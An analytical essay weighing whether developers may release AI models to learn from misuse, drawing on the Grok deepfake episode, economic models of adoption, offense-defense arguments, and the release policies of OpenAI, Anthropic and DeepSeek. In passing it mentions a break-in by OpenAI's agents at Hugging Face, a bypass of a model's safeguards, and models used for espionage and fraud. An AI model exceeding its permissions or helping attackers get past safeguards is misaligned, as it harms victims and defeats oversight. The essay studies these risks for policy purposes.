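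The researchers used explicit content as a stand-in for non-consensual content, which they could not count directly. Evidence of the harm itself comes from organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material. It found 3,440 realistic AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The figures cover only what the charity found and don't show which models people used to make the videos.

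Removing the models from websites has had limited success. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new laws, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. Users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

### Counting only what a release adds

The harm a release adds is the total harm that occurs minus what would have occurred without the release. People were already making fake sexual images with Photoshop long before AI, and Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X goes much further than Grok.

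Grok still seems to have added greatly to the harm. Even if all 311,762 images it posted in the nine days before Musk's post were sexualised images of women, the number of such images would have risen by about 1.5 million in the next nine days. Some of the people who asked for them might otherwise have used another tool, but most other tools did not publish the results underneath the victim's photograph.

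In cybersecurity, the added harm is much harder to estimate, because intruders already had plenty of tools. Anthropic could attribute the theft of European political records to an activist using Claude because it had the conversations, but those don't show how many records the activist would have stolen without Claude. Claude carried out most of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, but the suspected state-sponsored group behind it could presumably have hired more hackers instead.

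Google thinks it caught an apparently AI-built exploit before it was widely used, so the exploit may have added little damage. When intruders run an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, investigators may find signs of AI in the break-in but be unable to tell which model the intruders used, let alone whether an older one would have been enough.

Suppose investigators attribute 100 break-ins to people using a newly released model. The release added 20 break-ins if 80 would have happened anyway, but 70 if only 30 would have. The records of the break-ins could look the same in both cases. Investigators also couldn't tell from the number of break-ins whether the model made each one faster or more damaging.

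Counting only added harm can also understate each developer's responsibility. If five public models can all help with the same attack, each developer can truthfully say that attackers would have used one of the other four. Each release then appears to add no harm, even though there might have been far fewer attacks if none of the five had been released.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* discusses a similar excuse, which it calls the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. It argues that obstacles reduce harm even when determined people can get around them. It cites a digital piracy study, which found that removing links to pirated films from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is more convincing for fake sexual images, which teenagers with little technical skill often make, than for intrusions by professionals, who will take the trouble to find another model.

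### People who never signed up

The women whose clothes Grok removed in images often had no part in the release beyond having once posted a photograph. Some were celebrities or politicians, but others appeared to be ordinary users of X. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that everyday photographs were enough to make the images. One woman replied to an image of herself, "I didn't give you my permission".

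Victims also had to find the images and ask X to delete them, while X gained from the traffic. Its head of product announced on 6 January that four days of heavy use had brought the highest engagement in its history, though he didn't mention the images. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. A company that bears little of the harm has less reason to prevent it, unless courts or regulators make it pay.

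Harm from misuse in other fields is distributed in much the same way. The people in the stolen political records may never have used Claude. The victims of the dating-app fraud that Anthropic uncovered were talking to Claude without knowing it. In all these cases, the developer could use what it learned to improve its safeguards, but the people already harmed gained little or nothing from that.

Victims can recover some of their losses. A bank can refund a fraudulent payment, and a company can restore its files from a backup. But nobody can make a person's political opinions private again after a thief has published them, and X cannot delete the copies of an image that people have saved. X's own deletions were also slow and incomplete. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still up on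 15 January, and that people with a direct link could still open some that X had removed.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, because nobody can recall published weights. They add that the lack of a catastrophe so far does not prove safety.

### An experiment on the public?

If a developer releases a system to find out how people will misuse it, the release looks like an experiment, and the people it may harm look like its subjects. The Belmont Report, which a US government commission published in 1979, requires researchers to obtain informed consent from human subjects and says research should not place its burdens on people who are unlikely to benefit from the results. Users of an app can at least read its terms and decide not to sign up, but people who appear in users' pictures don't have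 that choice.

Canadian privacy law supports a similar conclusion without treating the release as research. Companies generally need consent to use personal information, and Dufresne found that X had no valid consent to use people's photographs for sexualised deepfakes (Mondaq's *A Grok And A Hard Place*). He also objected that the safeguards came too late: "These measures should’ve been put in place at the outset" (BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*).

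Defenders of release can reply that people learn about every important technology partly by using it. Doctors discover rare side effects only after a drug has reached far more patients than any trial could include. And nobody could consult everyone a new car or search engine might affect.

Withholding a model also harms people without their consent. If a developer keeps a security model from a hospital, and criminals then exploit a flaw that the model would have found, patients suffer because of the developer's caution. Such victims are harder to identify than the women on X, because nobody can show which flaw a hospital would have fixed. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, which suggests how much people could lose if developers shared nothing. They acknowledge that evidence for open-weight AI is still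 limited.

This is a good reply to anyone who would forbid release until a developer could rule out all harm, but a poor defence of what xAI did. Before doctors learn about a drug from its wider use, the manufacturer has to test it on volunteers and regulators have to approve it. xAI could have found the main problem with its image editor by testing it on photographs of consenting staff.

Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, accepts that nobody can fully know a technology's effects before society uses it. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he therefore treats its introduction as a social experiment and proposes conditions for running one responsibly. Those in charge should contain the hazards as far as is reasonable, expand gradually, monitor what happens and be willing to stop. Since it is often impossible to ask everyone affected, he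 also looks for approval from democratically legitimate bodies. Victims of irreversible harm should receive compensation.

Anthropic's trial of its cyber safeguards on the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 meets several of these conditions, though no public body approved it. OpenAI's release of Sora 2 meets some of them, because it started with invited users and paused videos of King. xAI did much less. It agreed to quarterly reports and independent audits but rejected Dufresne's recommendation to suspend the image generator until it could show that its safeguards worked, which he had no power to enforce.

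## When is what a release teaches worth the harm it risks?

Van de Poel's conditions describe how to run a social experiment responsibly, but people may learn too little from even a well-run experiment to justify the harm it risks. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for how much better a result people can expect if they learn something before deciding than if they decide without it. Information that would not change anyone's decision has no value in this sense.

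A developer considering a release to gather misuse data should count only what it would learn beyond closed testing and could act on. Discovering a new jailbreak is worth much more to a company that can retrain a classifier within days than to one that has published its model's weights. The developer should then subtract the additional harm the release causes while it is learning.

### An example with invented numbers

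Suppose safeguards built with live misuse data would prevent $40 million in later losses, and safeguards built with red-teaming alone would prevent $30 million. Release therefore prevents an extra $10 million in losses, even though the developer could truthfully say that its finished safeguards prevent $40 million. If early misuse causes $15 million in losses before the developer repairs the safeguards, release causes $5 million more in losses than it prevents.

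The developer could first try the safeguards on a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7. Suppose this prevents only 6 more units of harm than red-teaming would, but causes only 3, for a net benefit of 3 units.

Suppose full release also carries a 1% chance of a disaster that does 5,000 units of harm. That adds 50 units to the expected harm.

| Option | Later harm prevented, beyond red-teaming | Harm while learning | Average loss from disaster | Balance |
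|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release, no chance of disaster | 10 | 15 | 0 | −5 |
| Trial on a weaker model | 6 | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Full release, 1% chance of disaster | 10 | 15 | 50 | −55 |

Learning more from full release could not make it worthwhile here. Even if defenders learned nothing from red-teaming and early misuse did no ordinary harm, full release would prevent 40 units of harm and cause an average of 50.

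The result depends mostly on the 1%, which is the hardest number to know. Even with no other harm, 10 units of learning would outweigh the disaster only if its chance were below 10/5,000, or 0.2%. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer would need about 1,500 comparable releases without a disaster to be confident of that from experience, and frontier models don't come out nearly that often. The developer therefore has to estimate the risk from what the model can do and how well the safeguards hold, and it learns much of that in closed tests.

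A trial on a weaker model also makes a later full release harder to justify, because the developer has already learned some of what it would learn from full release. If full release alone would have provided lessons worth 10 units, and the trial has already provided 6 of them, full release now adds only 4 units to weigh against the harm it risks.

A release whose lessons don't outweigh its harm may well be justified on other grounds, since learning is rarely the only reason to release a model. Suppose that, leaving aside the chance of disaster, full release would cause 5 more units of harm than its lessons prevent, but would also give people 20 units of ordinary benefit, such as faster programming. The net benefit would be 15 units, and the developer could reasonably release the model because it is useful, though not for the lessons alone. The distinction matters when a developer can keep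 most of the usefulness and avoid most of the harm, as Anthropic tried to do by blocking many of Fable 5's cyber functions.

### Learning from use and learning in the laboratory

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) study a similar choice for AI as a whole in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They model a society that learns about a new technology's risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Starting slowly helps because people can change course more easily before many industries depend on the technology, as Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* explains. Companies left alone would adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the harm from misuse.

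Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that this advice depends on how people learn. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans considers the case where people can learn only by using it.

He imagines a planner who chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). Full adoption brings a benefit *b* per period. If the technology is harmful, full adoption also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The planner initially believes the technology is harmful with probability *µ*, and gives the second period a weight *δ*, slightly below 1. If it is harmful, the planner discovers this in the first period with a probability equal to the level of adoption, from no chance at zero adoption to certainty at full adoption.

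If the planner can withdraw the technology, full adoption at the start yields *b* − *µd* on average in the first period. In the second, the planner keeps the technology only if it has proved harmless, which has a probability of 1 − *µ*. The total is:

*b* − *µd* + *δ*(1 − *µ*)*b*

This total is positive when *µ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*). (Gans's January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but the plus sign follows from the total above.) With a benefit of 1, damage of 5 and a *δ* of 0.9, a planner who could learn nothing should adopt the technology only if the chance of harm is below 20%. One who can learn from use and then withdraw should accept a chance of up to about 32%. At 30%, this planner expects to lose 0.5 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second.

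The answer changes if the planner cannot reduce adoption later. The table uses the same numbers to show how widely the planner should adopt the technology in the first period.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learn from use, can withdraw | Learn from use, cannot withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Fully | Fully | 73% |
| 22% | Not at all | Fully | 44% |
| 30% | Not at all | Fully | Not at all |
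| 40% | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |

When adoption is permanent, an optimistic planner should stop short of a full rollout, and a slightly pessimistic one may still want a partial rollout. According to Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans similarly prefers small-scale experiments to a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage.

Gans also considers "lab learning", in which tests reveal harm without any adoption. He leaves open whether the laboratory or real use gives clearer evidence, but waiting for laboratory results can be better than adopting immediately even if they are much less reliable than evidence from real use. If the chance of harm is 30% and a test would detect a harmful technology 75% of the time, waiting one period for the result is worth 0.36, compared with 0.13 for adopting immediately. With the other numbers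 unchanged, waiting is better whenever the test would detect more than about 54% of harmful technologies. Gans's argument for speed therefore depends on closed testing being poor. It may be poor for the harms he has in mind, which *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* (Economic Policy) lists as misinformation, disruption to education and job losses.

Gans's model fits misuse less well because it assumes that the more people use a harmful technology, the more likely the planner is to notice the harm. Teachers will probably notice if many students stop learning to write, but an intruder tries to avoid detection. Gans's planner concludes that a technology is safe if everyone has adopted it and no harm has been seen. But if monitoring would miss serious misuse half the time, seeing none should lower a 30% chance of harm only to about 18%.

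He also assumes that damage grows in proportion to adoption. On that assumption, a small pilot carries little risk, since a release to 1% of the public can do at most 1% of the damage. But one person with a working weapon design may do nearly all the damage. A developer can vet users to keep that person out, but it will then learn little about what such people do.

### Making a developer test, and making it pay

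*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) focuses more on whether a developer will test enough. Gans explains that in its model, a developer can learn about harm from a beta test, which costs money but exposes almost nobody to it. Testing benefits the public more than the developer because other people bear part of any harm, so a developer that considers only its own profit will test too little.

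Guerreiro and colleagues find that neither requiring tests nor requiring approval before release is enough. A developer that has to test still has little reason to act on a bad result if other people will suffer the consequences. They find that when testing is cheap, a government can come close to the best outcome by requiring tests and making developers liable for harm to others, even if the law limits how much a developer can lose.

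The model supports closed testing better than Gans's does, but it assumes that a beta test will show what the public would experience. That assumption often fails for misuse because the testers are not criminals. A legal duty to test for specific kinds of misuse could correct some omissions, such as the reported failure to check for non-consensual sexual images in Stable Diffusion's beta test. It would help less with misuse that nobody had imagined, such as dating-app studios.

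Liability also requires a court to connect the harm to the developer. That was fairly easy with Grok, which published its images under its own name, but much harder after a break-in. A developer that expects to escape most claims will behave almost as if it had no liability. Developers of open-weight models may have the best chance of escaping claims, because nobody keeps central records of how people use their models.

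### Does the knowledge help attackers or defenders more?

Neither economic model distinguishes between attackers and defenders. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020) do so in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, where they examine whether publishing AI research makes misuse more or less likely. They consider whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and how well each side can use it. For defenders, it also matters whether anyone is working on a solution, whether a good one exists and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it. They note that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because somebody can write a patch, but warn against assuming the same of AI research.

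Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, ask when a developer or government should restrict a capability. They describe a "Misuse Chain", in which somebody acquires the means to do harm, uses them and hurts people, and others then respond. Society mostly intervenes late in this chain, when it is clearer who meant harm. Police, for example, spend more effort on solving crimes than on controlling what people could use to commit them. Restricting a capability, by contrast, also affects people who mean no harm.

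Anderljung and Hazell weigh these effects by multiplying two ratios. The first is the harm from misuse divided by the value of legitimate use. The second is the percentage by which a restriction reduces misuse divided by the percentage by which it reduces legitimate use. Suppose misuse does 20 units of harm, legitimate use is worth 100, and a classifier prevents 90% of the harm but also 5% of the legitimate use. The ratios are 0.2 and 18, and their product is 3.6. This equals the 18 units of harm prevented divided by the 5 units of value lost, so a restriction is worthwhile when the product is above 1.

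If a developer can use live traffic to reduce the lost value from 5% to 1%, the same classifier's score under the formula rises from 3.6 to 18. This improvement doesn't require anyone to be harmed, because it comes from harmless requests that the classifier would wrongly have blocked.

Anderljung and Hazell conclude that restricting a capability makes sense when measures later in the misuse chain are not enough, the potential harm is severe, and there is a known way to restrict the capability without affecting many legitimate users.

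#### Computer break-ins

Defenders in cybersecurity can often use what they learn to make lasting repairs. Once Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, attacks that exploit it stop working on every computer that has the update. Strong models also help with the repairs. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. It had also helped them write working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel (core) of Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI had sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches.

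OpenAI did not need misuse data for any of this. If a capability helps defenders more than attackers, that is a good reason to give it to defenders, but it doesn't show that anyone should release it publicly to study how criminals use it. The two arguments are easy to confuse because both favour wider access. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that they argued defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. Hugging Face had used open-weight models that month to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its work as an attack.

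That is a strong argument for giving defenders better access, and it does not depend on anyone learning from misuse. It is weaker where patches arrive slowly, as they did in the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned.

Live misuse data help defenders recognise how attackers work. After the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, Anthropic began to look for long chains of autonomous actions. Knowing this pattern would help any company that monitors a model or network.

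Applying Anderljung and Hazell's conditions to cybersecurity therefore gives mixed results. Later measures such as patches, backups and prosecution prevent only some of the harm. Restrictions on finding flaws are poorly targeted because an analyst and an intruder may make the same request, while restrictions on writing complete exploits affect fewer people. For personalised phishing, where a harmful message can look just like marketing, Anderljung and Hazell prefer to keep the model behind an API, log suspicious requests and investigate users who make them repeatedly. A developer can learn a good deal from such a release, provided that it withholds or restricts the most damaging functions.

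#### Biological and chemical weapons

Anderljung and Hazell use a chemical example to show why some capabilities need early restrictions. In 2021, two researchers reversed the setting that penalised toxic molecules in MegaSyn, a program for designing drugs. They ran it for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, and it listed more than 40,000 molecules, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Defenders have no equivalent of a software patch to protect people from such molecules. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such programs only through an API that blocks highly toxic results, with an approval process for researchers who need those results. They expect controls outside AI, such as checks on orders to chemical suppliers, to matter even more.

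Biological defences are slow too. Companies developed COVID-19 vaccines in record time, but the public still waited most of a year for the first doses. If a developer discovered that someone had used its model to make a contagious pathogen, it could retrain its classifier in an afternoon, but that wouldn't protect anyone from the pathogen that already existed.

In Gans's model, the benefit of learning grows with the damage a technology could do, but the expected harm from learning by use grows faster. If full adoption of a harmful technology did damage of 50 instead of 5, the planner should no longer accept a 32% chance of harm, only one below about 4%.

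Developers would also learn less from a biological release than from a cyber release, because live traffic contains so few serious biological cases. Anthropic did learn from real use that it had to plan for professional scientists, but it learned this partly from a researcher whom its classifiers had restricted to two weak models. A developer can learn a lot about who will seek help with dangerous biology from the requests people make to a model that can provide little of it.

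Restricting a biology capability can also do harm by holding back useful research. The restrictions on Fable 5 block many harmless biology questions, and shortly before the pandemic of 2020, few people would have objected to a tool that sped up vaccine research. The developer can reduce this harm by giving vetted researchers access. Letting unvetted strangers use the full capability would not reduce it much, because the requests the developer needs to calibrate the restrictions come from the researchers.

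### What OpenAI and Anthropic require of themselves

OpenAI has argued for iterative deployment more than any other developer, but its rules for the most dangerous capabilities require safeguards before release. When OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework, it credited "practical experience with iterative deployment" with improving its safety work. Under Version 2, which came into use in April 2025, a model with High capability must have strong safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability must have them even during development, according to AINews. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

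The Critical level was hypothetical until September 2026, when OpenAI announced that its new model, Astra, had reached it in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and develop exploits for many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August the company was already rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching such thresholds.

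So under the framework, the chance to learn doesn't justify releasing a High-capability model before its safeguards are good enough. But OpenAI decides what is good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how certain the company must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A company that hopes to learn from a release could set the standard low without breaking any rule.

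The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, as long as this doesn't increase the overall risk. That is sensible if the rival's model has made OpenAI's safeguards pointless, but several developers could then lower their standards one after another, each truthfully claiming to add little risk.

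Anthropic followed the same order with its most capable models in 2026. It released Fable 5 with a wide safety margin and waited until after the launch to learn how to block fewer harmless requests.

Starting with a wide safety margin on a classifier and then narrowing it is probably the best way to reconcile learning from release with caution. If the classifier blocks a programmer's harmless question, the programmer loses some time and the company finds out from complaints. If it lets an intruder through, somebody else may lose far more and the company may never know. A developer that starts with a wide margin will therefore learn mostly from complaints, rather than from harm to victims, as it would if it started with a narrow margin and widened it. Even a wide margin can fail, as the Amazon bypass of Fable 5 showed.

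OpenAI paused some of its training, and Anthropic has also slowed development. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to gain time for safeguards, 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so it can fix very little after a release. On 3 December 2026, it posted a summary of its risk policy on its website. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek compares each new model with other companies' models to assign it a tier in each area. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) sets out the conditions.

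| Tier | The model's capability | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against a red line, strict safeguards, tests without external guardrails and approval by an ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
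| L3 | At or above the frontier | No publication unless the analysis finds a documented margin of safety between the remaining risk and the red line |

DeepSeek tests models without the filters it uses on its own website because those filters are not released with the weights. For L2 models, it prioritizes safeguards that still work after publication. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

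DeepSeek still defends open weights because, it argues, they speed up research, let outsiders inspect a model and allow organisations to keep data on their own machines. Learning about misuse is not one of its reasons. After publication, it follows news reports and research about its models and accepts feedback. What it learns may improve its next model, but not the copies people have already downloaded. In October, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

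The tiers depend on what other developers have already published. DeepSeek could put a model slightly weaker than Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in L1 for cybersecurity, even though GLM-5.3 can carry out complete attacks. If another company then published something stronger, the limit for L1 would rise again, which is the weakness of counting only the harm each release adds. DeepSeek's policy partly addresses this by requiring assessors to record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one.

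Outsiders will find it hard to tell how strict the policy is. DeepSeek keeps the record of the safety margin internally, and its ethics committee consists of at least seven people from the company's teams, though it can invite outside experts. However, the company paid for an independent assessment of one of its models by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, which published the results in November.

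### Government rules

Government rules may also limit what Chinese developers can release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that China's commerce ministry proposed in October 2026 to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Tencent and Moonshot then reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models before releasing them, and Alibaba did not release the weights of its latest flagship model. Under such a ban, developers could not release these capabilities abroad to learn from their misuse.

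American and European rules deal with risk both before and after release. NIST's draft guidance on misuse, first published in 2024, is voluntary. It asks developers to make sure they have managed the risk of misuse before they deploy a model, and to collect information about misuse afterwards and respond to it. Developers following this sequence use live data to correct a judgement they have already made, so planning to collect the data doesn't excuse them from making that judgement before release.

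The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning severe, large-scale risks, and to report serious incidents. Developers that sign a more detailed code of practice commit to a framework for keeping those risks acceptable and to telling the EU's AI Office about it. They also monitor their models after release. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices meet these rules and a similar California law.

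The code leaves much of the judgement about what is acceptable to the developer, as do OpenAI's and DeepSeek's policies. A developer that wants to learn from a release may therefore call its safeguards sufficient and release the model, without having to argue that what it learns justifies the risk. Governments can still overrule the developer, as the United States did with its export controls on Fable 5, but by then the model has already reached the public.
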